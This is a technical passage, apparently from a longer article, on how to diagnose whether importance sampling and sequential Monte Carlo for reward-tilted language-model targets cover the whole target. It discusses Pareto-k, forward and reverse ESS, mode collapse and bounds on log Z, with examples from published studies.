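Rewards with an exponential upper tail show how k depends on β. Let the base model be the proposal, and let the probability that a reward exceeds t be e^(−λt), where λ is the rate. A weight exp(r/β) exceeds x when the reward exceeds β log x, so

P(w > x) = P(r > β log x) = x^(−λβ).

The importance weights have a Pareto tail with k = 1/(λβ), so halving the temperature β doubles k. With λ = 1, a temperature of 2 gives k = 0.5 and a temperature of 1 gives k = 1.

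When k is below 1, Z is 1/(1 − k), and the rewards under the target are still exponential, with the smaller rate λ(1 − k). At k = 1, Z becomes infinite and the target no longer exists, so a better sampler would not help. The table shows what happens as k approaches 1, for λ = 1.

| β | k | Population ESS per draw | Average reward under the target | Draws needed by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
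| 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0 | 11 | 100 billion |
| 1 | 1 | no target | no target | no target |

In this example, one of N draws on average has a reward above log(N)/λ, and the share of the target above that level is N^(k−1). This share is 10% when N equals 10^(1/(1−k)), the minimum sample size under the rule of thumb. Following the rule therefore means taking enough draws that only about a tenth of the target lies beyond the highest reward a run is likely to reach.

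The exponent 1/(1 − k) in the required number of draws is the ratio of the target's average reward to the base model's, so each time the target's average rises by the base model's average, the required number of draws grows tenfold. Going from 1,000 draws to a million lowers the smallest usable β only from 1.5 to 1.2.

The other sample-size measures do worse on this tail. Population ESS is zero for β ≤ 2, although the estimates still converge. For k between 0.5 and 1, sample ESS grows roughly as N^(2−2k), so its share of N goes to zero. The exp(KL) rule errs in the opposite direction and gives too few draws. At β = 1.25 it gives 11, but about 62% of the target lies above the reward that one draw in 11 exceeds. The rule works only when log W stays close to its average under the target, and here log W has a standard deviation of 4, while the KL divergence is only 2.4.

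Because k is inversely proportional to β, a user can compare temperatures with a single batch of draws from the base model. For an exponential tail, 1/λ is the average amount by which rewards above a cutoff exceed it. If the top 94 of 1,000 rewards exceed the next highest by 0.35 on average, then k is about 0.35 at β = 1 and 0.7 at β = 0.5, which is slightly above the threshold for 1,000 draws. At β = 0.35, k reaches 1.

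### Why a limit on the reward may not help

Real rewards are bounded. A correctness check returns 0 or 1, and any reward model has a maximum score r_max. With the base model as proposal, no weight can exceed exp(r_max/β), so all moments of the weights are finite and the k of the true tail is at most 0. The error must therefore eventually shrink like 1/√N, and one could dismiss a fitted k of 0.8 as an artefact.

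Even when rewards are bounded, the fitted k may stay high at any sample size that anyone will use. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 1.25, as in the table, and rewards are cut off at 20. The chance that 1,000 draws from the uncut distribution would include a reward above 20 is about two in a million, so the cut changes almost nothing observable, and the fitted k is still around 0.8. About 24% of the target lies above a reward of 6.9, which only one draw in a thousand exceeds on average. The variance of the weights is now finite, but 1 + χ² is about 11,000, so 1,000 draws are far too few. Getting a single reward between 19 and 20 would take about 280 million draws on average.

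If the rewards were capped lower, at 5, a run of 1,000 draws would include several near the cap, the largest weights would be close together, and the fitted k would fall. The cap therefore affects k only when draws come close to it, which is also when it starts to help the estimate.

Vehtari and colleagues show the same effect in high dimensions. Their target is a normal distribution and their proposal is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, so the weights are bounded. They took 10,000 draws at each of several dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The fitted k was negative at first but rose past 0 and then past 0.7 as the dimension grew. At 128 dimensions, all but a few draws had weights of practically zero. At 512, the error shrank at about N^(−1/4), so halving it required 16 times as many draws. At 1,024, the upper limit on the weights was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and the weights of the actual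 draws were far below it.

Long texts can create the same problem when the proposal is a different model. The weight then includes the product of the ratios p0/q for every token. Even if no single ratio exceeds 1.1, the product can reach 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 tokens.

Even rewards with a thinner tail than the exponential can give a high fitted k. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, every moment of the weights is finite and the true k is 0. But if β is a third of the rewards' standard deviation, the target's average reward is three standard deviations above the base model's, a level that only one base-model draw in 740 exceeds. In a run of 1,000 draws, the fitted k will usually be well above 0.7, and the warning is correct because so few draws have rewards typical of the target.

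### A separate region that the sampler has not reached

In all of these examples, the missing part of the target lies further along a tail that the sampler has started to explore. The same is true of the coin example in the previous section, where 3,700 draws would give a k well above 1 even though most such runs miss over half of the target. Extrapolating from the largest weights works in these cases because the unseen weights follow the same pattern.

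The Pareto-k check fails when the draws don't reach the upper tail of the rewards. Suppose the rewards in the region the sampler visits are uniform between 0 and 1, and β = 1. The weights then lie between 1 and 2.72, and their density is still positive at the upper limit, so k is −1, far below every threshold. The sample ESS is about 92% of the number of draws.

Suppose the example also includes a region with a base-model probability of one in a million and a reward of 15. This region contributes 3.3 to Z and everything else contributes 1.7, so it holds 66% of the target. A run of 1,000 draws misses it 99.9% of the time, and k is then still about −1. If the region's reward were 20, it would hold 99.6% of the target, but k would be the same in the runs that miss it. In the type A example, a run without an A has equal weights, so the check has no tail to fit.

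Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a tail can look thin in a small sample when the true tail is thick, and cite the discrete counterexample of Chatterjee and Diaconis. They call such cases artificial and report seeing none in their simulations or applications except with very small samples. This is evidence for the problems they work on, many of which involve reweighting a Bayesian posterior to a similar one with an observation left out, where the two distributions usually overlap. It is much weaker evidence for text, where a rare proof strategy could easily lie outside what the model normally writes.

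They also list several studies that use k to judge variational approximations, including Yao and colleagues (2018). A variational approximation is a simple distribution fitted to a complicated one, and it can leave out a whole mode. If it does, its draws will not include that mode, and a k calculated from their weights will not reveal that the mode is missing, as in the uniform example.

### Pareto smoothing inside sequential Monte Carlo

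Vehtari and colleagues expected smoothing to reduce the variance of particle filters and suggested using k to control when a filter regenerates its particles. Tan, Walker and Everitt tried both ideas on numerical problems and found minimal benefit (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026).

The first experiments move 1,000 particles from a standard normal distribution through a series of intermediate distributions to a target. One target has its mean shifted by 10, another has a variance of 0.00001, and a third has a variance of 10. The standard sampler resamples at every step, then applies random moves that separate copies of the same particle while leaving the current distribution unchanged. The other five versions smooth the weights, resample and move the particles only when k exceeds 0.7, or combine these two changes in different ways.

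Adding intermediate distributions improved accuracy much more than smoothing did. Smoothing gave a small, consistent gain only for the wide target, and only when the steps were large. When smoothing replaced resampling and moves, its bias built up from step to step and the results were very poor. Waiting for k to reach 0.7 also worked badly, with large errors in the estimated second moment for the shifted and wide targets.

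The explanation seems to be that SMC already avoids the conditions in which smoothing helps. Smoothing is most useful when k is between 0.5 and 0.7. SMC users typically choose steps small enough to keep ESS near 90% of the particle count, and these steps need not give a k in that range. For the narrow target, they always give a negative k. Tan and colleagues found no fixed conversion between ESS and k, because the ESS for a given k depends on how the two distributions differ.

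The next experiments used models that can be simulated but whose probabilities cannot be calculated, where every move requires a computationally demanding simulation. In a model of exchange-rate returns, resampling only when k exceeded 0.7 cut the average number of resampling steps from 115 to fewer than 4 and the running time from 58 seconds to 14.5, but it made the errors in the four parameters 7 to 22 times as large. Truncating the largest weights was often as accurate as smoothing them. In a predator–prey model, truncation was the most accurate of the methods that needed less computation for all three parameters.

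These results apply only partly to text. Most of the text samplers described earlier do not move their particles after resampling, and they add tokens instead of passing through a series of distributions over the same variables. The finding about timing probably still applies, since ESS is usually low when k reaches 0.7. A text sampler that waited until then would resample late, after spending computation on drafts with almost no weight.

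### How reliable k is as a warning

Tan and colleagues used k to control a sampler, while Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested it as a warning sign by comparing it with measurable errors. Cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts data that it was not fitted to. Importance sampling reduces the computation by reweighting draws from a single fit to all the data, instead of refitting the model each time some of the data is left out. Each omitted part has its own set of weights and its own k.

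The study covers 37 combinations of models and data sets, with 100 runs of 4,000 draws for each combination. A more accurate method supplied the reference values. Vehtari and Bockting trust a run only if every k is at most 0.7 and the error predicted from the draws is below 1 nat, a unit of log-probability.

Pareto smoothing was accurate when every k was at most 0.7. Above that, the predicted bias was mostly 4 to 17 times too small. On data about cockroach infestations, the predicted bias was about 10 nats and the actual bias was 249. On six combinations, the predicted error was below 1 nat but the true error was between 1.1 and 3.4. Only the k check, which uses the same weights as the error estimate, rejected those runs.

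The rule also raised false alarms. For two combinations the typical error was 0.5 nats or less, but the rule accepted only 1% and 11% of the runs. Vehtari and Bockting chose many of their cases to be difficult, so these rates do not show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

The study also found a large error that k did not detect. One version of the method calculated the weights with a rough approximation to an integral. This shifted the result by −22 nats, almost identically in every run, yet no k exceeded 0.44 and every run passed the check. A text sampler could fail similarly if a bug gave it the wrong proposal probabilities, because the weights might look well behaved even though they correspond to a different target.

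A low k is also less reassuring if someone adjusted the draws to get it. Moment matching shifts and rescales the draws to bring them closer to the target, then recalculates k. In these experiments it often brought k below 0.7 without making the estimate more accurate. Vehtari and Bockting tried accepting the original estimate whenever the matched draws passed the check. On one data set, 26 of the 35 runs accepted this way had errors above 1 nat. They think moment matching probably did poorly because it fits the adjustment to the same draws that it then reweights. Someone who tunes a text proposal until k looks good should therefore calculate the final k from fresh draws, although these can still miss a separate region.

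## A trained or truncated sampler that fits only part of the target

In the examples so far, the sampler could write every kind of answer, so a long enough run would eventually have found the missing ones. Top-p decoding, a common setting, removes that possibility because it ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their total reaches p, and never writes the rest.

Suppose a base model starts its answers with token A with probability 0.95 and token B with probability 0.05. The reward depends only on this first token, and exp(r/β) is 1 for A and 19 for B. Each token contributes 0.95 to the normalising constant Z, so Z is 1.9 and each token has probability 0.5 under the target.

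A decoder with p = 0.9 keeps only A, because A alone exceeds the cutoff. If we assume for simplicity that it truncates only the first token, it writes A with probability 1, and every weight is 0.95 × 1/1 = 0.95. Because the weights are all equal, the sample ESS equals the number of draws, however long the run, and the Pareto-k check has no tail to fit. But the estimate of Z is 0.95 instead of 1.9.

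Without truncation, the population ESS is only 19%, although a run of 1,000 draws would contain about 50 B's and estimate the target fairly well. Truncation raises the ESS to 100% by deleting the half of the target that made the weights uneven, so choosing decoding settings by ESS would favor the truncated sampler.

The probability lost to truncation can build up over a long text. If top-p removed 5% of the base model's probability at each of 100 steps, the texts the sampler could still produce would hold only 0.6% of the base model's probability. With a reward of zero everywhere, the target is the base model itself and Z is 1. Every weight would be 0.006, and ESS would still be 100%. In real text the share removed varies from step to step, so the weights vary too, but they reflect only differences among the texts that remain.

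### Zero probability and one in a million

An untruncated language model gives every token a positive probability, apart from rounding, so B always remains possible, but it can be so rare that a user would not notice the difference. Suppose a trained model opens with B once in a million answers. A run of 1,000 draws then contains no B 99.9% of the time, and the weights in such a run are all about 0.95, as they are with truncation.

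The two samplers differ only in the long run. The trained model's population ESS is 0.0004%, which a run of several million draws would reveal, while the truncated sampler's ESS stays at 100% however many draws are taken. Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradients should stay on Path* that the long-run guarantee is of little use when a sampler gives a region almost no probability, because no feasible number of draws will produce a reasonable estimate.

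A true zero is at least easy to repair. The user can draw one text in ten without truncation and compute the weights from the probability under this mixture. B then appears about once in 200 draws, with a weight of 190, and a run of 1,000 draws has only a 0.7% chance of missing it. No weight can exceed ten times what it would be with the base model as proposal. The population ESS of the mixture is about 2%, which is far below 100% but correct.

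### Why training by reverse KL can lose a region

Reward training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(q||σ), as the first section showed. Reverse KL needs samples only from the model. *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (Gerdes and Cheng, 2026) explains that outside language modelling, too, reverse KL is the usual choice when the target's probabilities are known only up to a constant, while forward KL is usual when target samples exist.

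The reverse KL also stays small when the model misses a region of the target. Suppose a model samples exactly from the target restricted to a region with probability ω. Then q/σ is 1/ω on every draw, and the reverse KL is log(1/ω). It is 0.69 when the model misses half of the target and 2.0 when it misses 87%. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

If a model covers the whole target, but one in ten of the texts it writes is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the target than under the model, its reverse KL is about 5. A model that cannot fit everything well therefore gets a lower reverse KL by fitting one region and leaving out the rest.

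A model flexible enough to fit both regions has no such reason to drop one. In the A and B example, exact training would raise the probability of B from 0.05 to one half. If a single log-odds parameter controls that probability, the slope of the reverse KL is q(B) q(A) log(q(B)/q(A)). The slope is −0.14 when B has probability 0.05 and −0.000014, or 10,000 times weaker, when B has probability one in a million. Real training also has to estimate its gradient from draws, and a batch without a B contains no information about B's reward.

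Relying on the model's own draws seems to matter as much as the choice of divergence. Zhang, Midgley and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models*, tuned samplers to minimise the average squared weight, which is the same as maximising population ESS. In principle, the penalty for losing a region of the target has no upper limit. But when they estimated the average squared weight from the sampler's own draws, the sampler often lost regions anyway, so they used paths that started from target samples instead.

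### High ESS with 87% of the target missing

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured how high ESS can be when this happens. The target was a mixture of eight well-separated Gaussian clusters in 16 dimensions, with known shares. As a control, Xu used a sampler that reproduces one cluster exactly. That cluster holds only 12.9% of the target, yet the sampler's ESS was between 0.98 and 1.00 in each run.

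Xu also trained normalizing flows by minimizing reverse KL. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple noise into samples through an invertible function, so a user can compute the probability of each sample. These flows reached only two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the target, yet their ESS was between 0.91 and 0.97.

Let S be the part of the target that the sampler reproduces, with share ω. On S, the proposal probability is σ(y)/ω, so each weight is Zσ(y) divided by σ(y)/ω, which is Zω. The weights are all equal, so ESS is at its maximum whether ω is 0.9 or 0.0001.

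The ESS can be high even if q only approximately fits the target on S. Xu proves that if the logarithms of q and of the target restricted to S differ by at most δ, the population ESS is at least e^(−4δ). All the weights then lie within a factor e^δ of Zω, and ω cancels in the ratio of the squared mean to the mean square. For δ = 0.1, a mismatch of about 10%, the ESS is at least 67%, and a sharper calculation raises this bound to 99%.

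Both arguments also hold for texts, with sums in place of integrals. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MDNS*, give the smallest discrete case, in which the target is split equally between two points and the sampler always returns the first. Their sampler fills in masked positions in a sequence, much as some language models do, but its targets are grids of magnetic spins. Because of this weakness in ESS, they also compared magnetisation and correlations between spins with reference values from a separate sampling method.

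### Lost regions and wrong proportions

A sampler can also reach every region and visit some of them too seldom. To separate the two problems, Xu divides the target into regions, where region j holds a share pⱼ of the target and receives a share qⱼ of the sampler's draws. The missing mass is the sum of the shortfalls:

M = Σ max(pⱼ − qⱼ, 0).

The support loss is the part of the missing mass that comes from regions where qⱼ = 0, and the rest comes from wrong proportions. The top-p decoder has a support loss of 0.5. A model that opened 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B would have no support loss but a missing mass of 0.4.

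The average weight detects the first problem. For a sampler confined to S, it estimates only the part of Z that comes from S:

average weight → Z × (1 − support loss).

In the top-p example, the average weight is 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Dividing it by an independent estimate of Z gives the covered share, and subtracting that from 1 gives the lost share. With 1,000 untruncated draws, the estimate of Z would be 1.9 with a standard error of 0.12, so the estimated lost share would be 0.50 ± 0.03.

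This comparison cannot detect wrong proportions. The model that writes A 90% of the time has weights of 1.06 for A and 9.5 for B, which average exactly 1.9 when weighted by how often the model writes each. The uneven weights do lower ESS, to a population value of 36%.

Xu tested both results on samplers built with known faults. Many-Well, the table's second target, has 32 regions. The last column gives the share of Z missing from the sampler's average weight.

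| Target | Sampler | Support loss | Wrong proportions | ESS | Gap in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Drops the lightest quarter of regions | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian mixture | Drops them and visits the rest equally | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian mixture | Visits all regions equally | 0 | 0.180 | 0.843 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian mixture | Favours heavy regions | 0 | 0.137 | 0.843 | −0.002 |
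| Many-Well | Visits all regions equally | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Many-Well | Strongly favours heavy regions | 0 | 0.540 | 0.013 | −0.037 |

The gap in Z closely matches the support loss and isn't affected by the proportions. ESS falls when the proportions are wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are. Two Gaussian-mixture samplers have the same ESS but miss different amounts of mass. Among the Many-Well samplers, the one that misses less mass has the lower ESS.

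The comparison also depends on an accurate reference value for Z. When Xu estimated Z with sequential Monte Carlo, the apparent support loss on the Gaussian mixture was about 0.06 instead of 0.104. If the reference sampler misses the same region as the proposal, the comparison shows no gap. In the type A example, a reference run of 1,000 base-model draws would usually miss that region too.

Both faults can arise in training. Xu trained the same kind of diffusion sampler on Many-Well under two gradient-clipping settings. With one setting, the sampler reached only one of 32 regions and missed 57% of the target. With the other, it reached all 32 but still missed 56%. The second result comes from only two runs, so it shows that training can produce wrong proportions, but not how often.

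With a finite number of draws, the two faults can be hard to tell apart. An untruncated language model has full support, so in theory its only fault can be wrong proportions. But if it writes B once in a million answers, a typical run has an average weight of 0.95 and an ESS of 100%, just as if B were impossible. Comparing that average with a good estimate of Z would then reveal the problem, even though the expected gap is zero by the theorem.

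### Why no finite search can rule out missing mass

Xu proves that no algorithm can confirm, from a finite number of queries to the target, that a sampler has missed none of it. The proof takes a target that the algorithm has examined and adds a narrow peak far from every point it queried. At those points the peak changes the target by less than the algorithm can measure, so the algorithm returns the same answer even though the peak can contain nearly all of the new target's probability.

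For text, the proof doesn't need to assume limited measurement precision. As with sample ESS in the first section, raising the reward of a text that a check never scored changes the target but not the check's result, even if that text ends up with 99% of the target's probability.

The argument assumes that we know nothing about the reward except the scores. A cap on the reward limits how much of the target's probability an unscored text can hold, as in the type A example. If the reward is a short, readable program, it might also be possible to prove something about texts that nobody has scored. A learned reward model gives little basis for such a proof.

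### Searching for the missing regions

Xu argues that finding evidence of missing mass can still take much less computation than repairing the sampler, because a check needs only one point in each missing region and an estimate of that region's size. The procedure for continuous targets has three steps.

1. Start an optimiser from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of the target, using the gradient and then the curvature.
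2. Estimate the mass around each peak from its height and curvature, as if the peak were Gaussian, and convert these masses to shares.
3. Draw from the sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, and add up the shortfalls.

The second step can be badly wrong about the mass of each peak and still give accurate shares, provided the error is about the same for every peak. This is why the procedure works on Many-Well, whose peaks have similar shapes even though they are not Gaussian.

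With 256 starting points, the search used 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler. Its average error in the missing mass was 0.018 on the Gaussian mixture, 0.0014 on Many-Well and 0.0008 on a rotated and stretched version. A tuned sequential Monte Carlo reference used between 70% and 282% of the training computation, and its errors were 0.015, 0.008 and 0.11, respectively. Xu had first tried a weaker reference, which would have made the search look about ten times better.

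Parallel tempering is a fairer comparison for the problem of wrong proportions, because it runs linked chains at several temperatures and estimates each region's share directly. It also found the right answer, using about 16 times as much computation as the search.

The search is less attractive in high dimensions because computing the curvature takes more work. Xu extrapolates that at about 700 dimensions the search would take as long as training. It can also miss regions, so Xu compares the peaks found from all the starting points with those found from a quarter of them, and distrusts the estimate if the full set yields noticeably more. Across 60 test configurations, 16 estimates passed this check, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01.

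But if each of R starts has a 1/R chance of reaching a region, there is about a 37% chance that they all miss it, and then neither the estimate nor the comparison shows that it is missing. This is the type A problem with optimisation runs in place of draws.

The hardest test was a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. At low temperatures, one arrangement holds essentially all the probability, so there are no other important arrangements to miss. At higher temperatures, several arrangements share the probability. Searches with 500 starts covered only about 63% of it at one temperature, though this varied widely between searches, and 3% to 4% at the hottest temperatures. Xu found no temperature at which the check worked and there was also something for it to detect.

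The first two steps have no direct equivalent for text. Text is discrete, so the target has no gradient or curvature with respect to it, which is why Xu excludes discrete samplers. One could differentiate with respect to the model's token embeddings, but a point between two embeddings is not a text and has no probability under the target.

Finding one good text that the sampler undersamples is also much less informative than finding a peak, because any single long text holds a negligible share of the target and there is no curvature from which to estimate its neighbours' share. The third step does apply to text. If someone can group texts, for example by final answer, and estimate each group's share by another method, comparing those shares with the sampler's output detects both kinds of fault.

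### Forward ESS

The most direct remedy is to compute the weights on samples from the target. Population ESS is one divided by the average of W = σ/q under the target, so target samples can estimate it as well as proposal samples can. The usual sample ESS, computed on the proposal's draws, is then called reverse ESS, and the version computed on target samples is forward ESS:

forward ESS = 1 / (average of w × average of 1/w).

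Both averages use target samples, and the second gives the unknown Z. If q covers the target, both versions of ESS approach the same value as the number of samples grows. If q leaves out a region of the target, the target samples include texts from that region, whose infinite weights make forward ESS zero.

Detecting a large gap takes very few samples from the target. If the sampler misses a share M of the target, the probability that n target samples all fall outside the missing region is (1 − M)ⁿ. For the top-p decoder, ten target samples would contain no B about once in a thousand tries. A missing region with 1% of the target takes about 300 samples to detect with 95% probability.

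Forward ESS requires samples from the target, which are hard to get. When the reward has a known maximum, rejection sampling produces exact target samples by accepting each base-model draw with probability exp(r/β) divided by its maximum. This accepts one draw in ten in the A and B example, but only one in 5,000 in the type A example, so forward ESS still requires many draws to find the rare answer. When target samples of text are available, they also give an upper bound on log Z, in addition to the usual lower bound.

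Approximate target samples bring back the original problem. If the Markov chain that generates them never enters a region, its samples can't be used to detect that the proposal misses that region. Vaitl and colleagues warn that collapse is hard to detect in problems where such chains fail.

### What forward ESS found in trained samplers

Vaitl and colleagues trained normalizing flows on a particle in a double-well potential, for which they could generate reliable target samples. In eight dimensions, standard reverse-KL training gave a reverse ESS of 0.99 and a forward ESS of 0.03. A less noisy gradient estimate raised forward ESS to 0.65 with the same reverse-KL objective. Reverse KL alone therefore does not determine how much of the target a sampler loses.

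Training with a forward KL estimated by reweighting the flow's own draws gave a forward ESS between 0.84 and 0.99. But in 64 dimensions, forward ESS was zero for every method, while reverse ESS ranged from 0.90 to 0.97.

Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, compared many samplers on a mixture of 40 equally likely Gaussian clusters. In 50 dimensions, a single fitted Gaussian had a reverse ESS of 0.997. Its reverse KL was 3.69, which is log 40, so it had evidently settled on one cluster and missed 97.5% of the target. A fitted Gaussian mixture had a reverse ESS of 1.000, but its underestimate of log Z implies it missed about 82% of the target. Both had a forward ESS of zero.

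The diffusion-based samplers in the comparison did not collapse in this way, yet none had a reverse ESS above 0.006, so ranking the samplers by reverse ESS would put the collapsed ones first. The comparison is a little unfair to the diffusion samplers, because their weights cover the whole path from noise to sample, which adds variation.

Blessing and colleagues conclude that estimates of log Z are poorly suited to judging collapse. The numbers are consistent with both this conclusion and Xu's, although the two seem to conflict. The single Gaussian's error in log Z is 3.66, almost exactly what Xu's formula predicts for one cluster out of 40. But samplers that cover more of the target and fit it badly can have errors of 30 or more, so a small error does not mean good coverage. This error measures support loss only when the weights are even enough for their average to be accurate.

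Forward ESS has the opposite weakness, because it reacts to any gap in the sampler's coverage but is a poor measure of the gap's size. In two dimensions, the fitted mixture had a forward ESS of zero even though it missed only about 4% of the target, judging by its estimate of Z. In 50 dimensions, forward ESS was zero for every sampler listed, including those that had not collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar false alarm with a small molecule. Forward ESS was close to zero when they weighted whole diffusion paths, but 35% when they used the same network with a slower method that computes the probability of each final sample. A high reverse ESS with a forward ESS near zero points to a missing region, while low values of both more often mean a poor fit overall.

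None of these trained samplers generates text. The formulas for ESS, the average weight and forward ESS are proven and apply to language models too, as does the proof that scores alone cannot certify coverage. The flows provide evidence only by analogy about how often reward training makes a language model lose part of its target. A flow starts from random parameters and may never sample some regions. A language model starts with much wider coverage because it is pretrained on human text with a forward-KL objective, which penalises omissions. It could still lose that coverage during reward training, and divergences measured on text models are better evidence about this than results from any physical system.

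### Counting proposals that do different work

Some samplers draw from several proposals at once, which gives another way to detect collapse. For this setting, Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, define an effective number of proposals (ENP). Let vₙ be the share of the total weight that comes from proposal n. For each of its samples, compare the weight of all nearby samples with the weight of nearby samples from proposal n alone. The average of this ratio is the redundancy ρₙ, which is about 1 if the proposal has its area to itself and about 5 if five equal proposals share the area. Then

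ENP = 1 / Σ vₙ² ρₙ.

Five equally weighted proposals in five different places give 1/(5 × 0.04 × 1) = 5. If all five are in the same place, the result is 1/(5 × 0.04 × 5) = 1.

On a two-dimensional target with five clusters, ESS was 73% with five proposals centred on the same cluster and 79% with one proposal on each cluster, so it hardly distinguishes the two arrangements. ENP was 1.0 in the first case and 5.0 in the second.

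Mousavi and Elvira also used ENP to decide when to relocate proposals that started bunched together. When they relocated proposals at low ENP, the proposals reached an average of 4.9 of the five clusters, with about one intervention per run. With a rule based on ESS, they reached 4.75 with 22 interventions, and the error in estimating the target's mean was more than four times as large. Mousavi and Elvira chose the two thresholds separately, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the relocated proposals also came from a known square that contained the whole target, which has no equivalent for text.

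For text, the proposals could be several prompts or fine-tuned models, and similarity could mean reaching the same conclusion or using similar wording. ENP would show whether the proposals duplicate one another, but it cannot detect a region that all of them miss. In the two-dimensional experiment, the sampler without relocation had a final ENP of 4.5 but reached only 3.6 clusters on average. Similarly, five prompts that each lead to a different style of answer opening with A could have an ENP of 5 and never produce one opening with B.

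## Toxic stories and product reviews checked with exact target samples

Unlike the physical systems in the previous section, text can be sampled directly from the base model, so rejection sampling produces exact target texts in reasonable time if the target is not too far from the base model. Zhao and colleagues used such texts to measure both forward and reverse KL between several text samplers and their targets. Their models were small and most of their texts were 10 to 20 tokens long. But their forward KL doesn't depend on the sampler's draws, so it can detect text that the sampler never produces.

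### When ESS counts exact draws

In the simplest target, the base model, TinyStories-33M, continues the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a" for ten tokens. The potential is 1 if a classifier gives the story more than a 99% chance of being toxic, and 0 otherwise. Finding one such story can take hundreds of thousands of draws.

With the base model as proposal, a story's weight is 1 if it is toxic and 0 otherwise. If h of the N draws are toxic, the weights and their squares both sum to h, so the sample ESS is h²/h = h. The h toxic stories are independent exact draws from the target, so by the formula in the previous section, the chance that they all miss a region that holds a share m of the target is (1 − m)^h. With 30 toxic stories and a region that holds a tenth of the target, this chance is about 0.04.

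ESS measures coverage here because every text in the target has the same weight, including the texts that nobody has drawn. The user knows this in advance from the potential and the proposal. The type A example doesn't meet this condition, since its target texts have weights of either 1 or 10,000. A trained proposal doesn't guarantee equal weights either, because the stories it seldom writes could have much larger weights.

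The formula applies to one region chosen in advance. If the target consists of ten equal regions, a set of 30 accepted stories misses at least one of them 37% of the time. At an acceptance rate of one in 200,000, collecting 30 stories takes about six million draws.

The same reasoning applies to graded rewards with a known maximum weight, where the number of draws that rejection sampling accepts replaces h. From a run of 1,000 answers with no type A, rejection sampling would usually accept none, although the sample ESS is 1,000. They differ because rejection sampling uses the maximum weight, which can't be determined from the drawn weights.

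Zhao and colleagues' implementation adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the yes/no potential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A run with no toxic stories then has N equal weights, so its sample ESS would be N instead of undefined. The failure can still be detected from the estimate of log Z, which is about −37 in such a run.

### Twist functions and the proposal they induce

To avoid the long wait for toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues train a network to steer the model toward them. The network computes a twist function ψ, which estimates the expected future potential V from the first section. Besides weighting partial texts for resampling, ψ can help to choose the next token:

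q(next token | prefix) ∝ p0(next token | prefix) × ψ(prefix + next token).

This is called the twist-induced proposal. Among all ways of drawing one token, it minimises the variance of that step's weight. The weight doesn't even depend on which token the sampler draws:

weight = Σ p0(token | prefix) ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix), summed over the vocabulary.

If ψ equals V everywhere, this weight is always 1 and the sampler draws exactly from the target. At the last token, the exact rule would need a classifier call for every word in the vocabulary, so the sampler uses ψ there too and corrects for it in the final weight.

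In the first section's example, the base model starts with A or B with equal probability, and V is 2 for A and 5 for B. A perfect twist function proposes B with probability 5/7. Suppose the training data included only the continuations of B with potential 1, which make up nine in ten of B's continuations. Then ψ would be 1 for B, and the sampler would propose B only a third of the time. This error would not show up in the weights until the sampler happened to draw one of the rare continuations with potential 41.

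Zhao and colleagues train ψ with contrastive twist learning. For each length t, it minimises the forward KL between the target's distribution over the first t tokens and the distribution that ψ implies. Each update raises ψ on the openings of target texts and lowers it on openings typical of the current ψ. They chose the forward KL hoping that early mistakes would not make the sampler discard drafts that would have ended well. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, which shares three authors with that work, uses a modified version to find low-reward text. Forward KL is preferred there because the proposal should cover as many kinds of bad output as possible.

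But the updates need target texts. When no exact ones are available, the method uses weighted draws from the current sampler instead, so a region with no draws contributes nothing to training. With a yes/no potential, there is no learning signal until the first toxic story appears. Zhao and colleagues therefore switched to graded potentials for most of their comparisons.

### Bounding log Z from above and below

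Measuring either divergence from the target requires log Z. The average of K weights, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z, but log Ẑ is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. Running the same calculation on a slightly different set of texts gives an upper bound.

Let Q be the distribution of K independent draws from the proposal. Let T be the distribution of a set in which one randomly chosen draw has been replaced by an exact sample from the target. The ratio of the two probabilities for any given set is

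T/Q = (1/K) Σ σ(yₖ)/q(yₖ) = Ẑ/Z.

So log Ẑ = log Z + log(T/Q). Averaging over each distribution in turn gives

average of log Ẑ under Q = log Z − KL(Q||T),

average of log Ẑ under T = log Z + KL(T||Q).

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the two averages lie on either side of log Z. The distance between them is the sum of the two divergences.

These divergences also bound the sampler's error. A text drawn from the set with probability proportional to its weight is an exact target sample if the set came from T, and the importance sampler's output if the set came from Q. Selecting one text cannot increase a KL divergence, so the output's reverse KL to the target is at most the gap below log Z, and its forward KL is at most the gap above. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result for sequential Monte Carlo, where the exact text must be kept through every resampling step.

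In the type A example, with 1,000 draws per run, the true log Z is 0.69, the lower bound is 0.23 and the upper bound is 1.35. The gaps of 0.46 and 0.65 are fairly close to the output's actual divergences, 0.40 and 0.57. A user who saw bounds 1.1 apart would know that something could be wrong, even though nine runs in ten have a perfect sample ESS.

The upper bound works only because half of the exact samples are of type A. If the supposedly exact samples came from a method that never finds type A, the upper calculation would also average 0.23, and the two bounds would agree almost perfectly on the wrong value.

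### Importance sampling against sequential Monte Carlo

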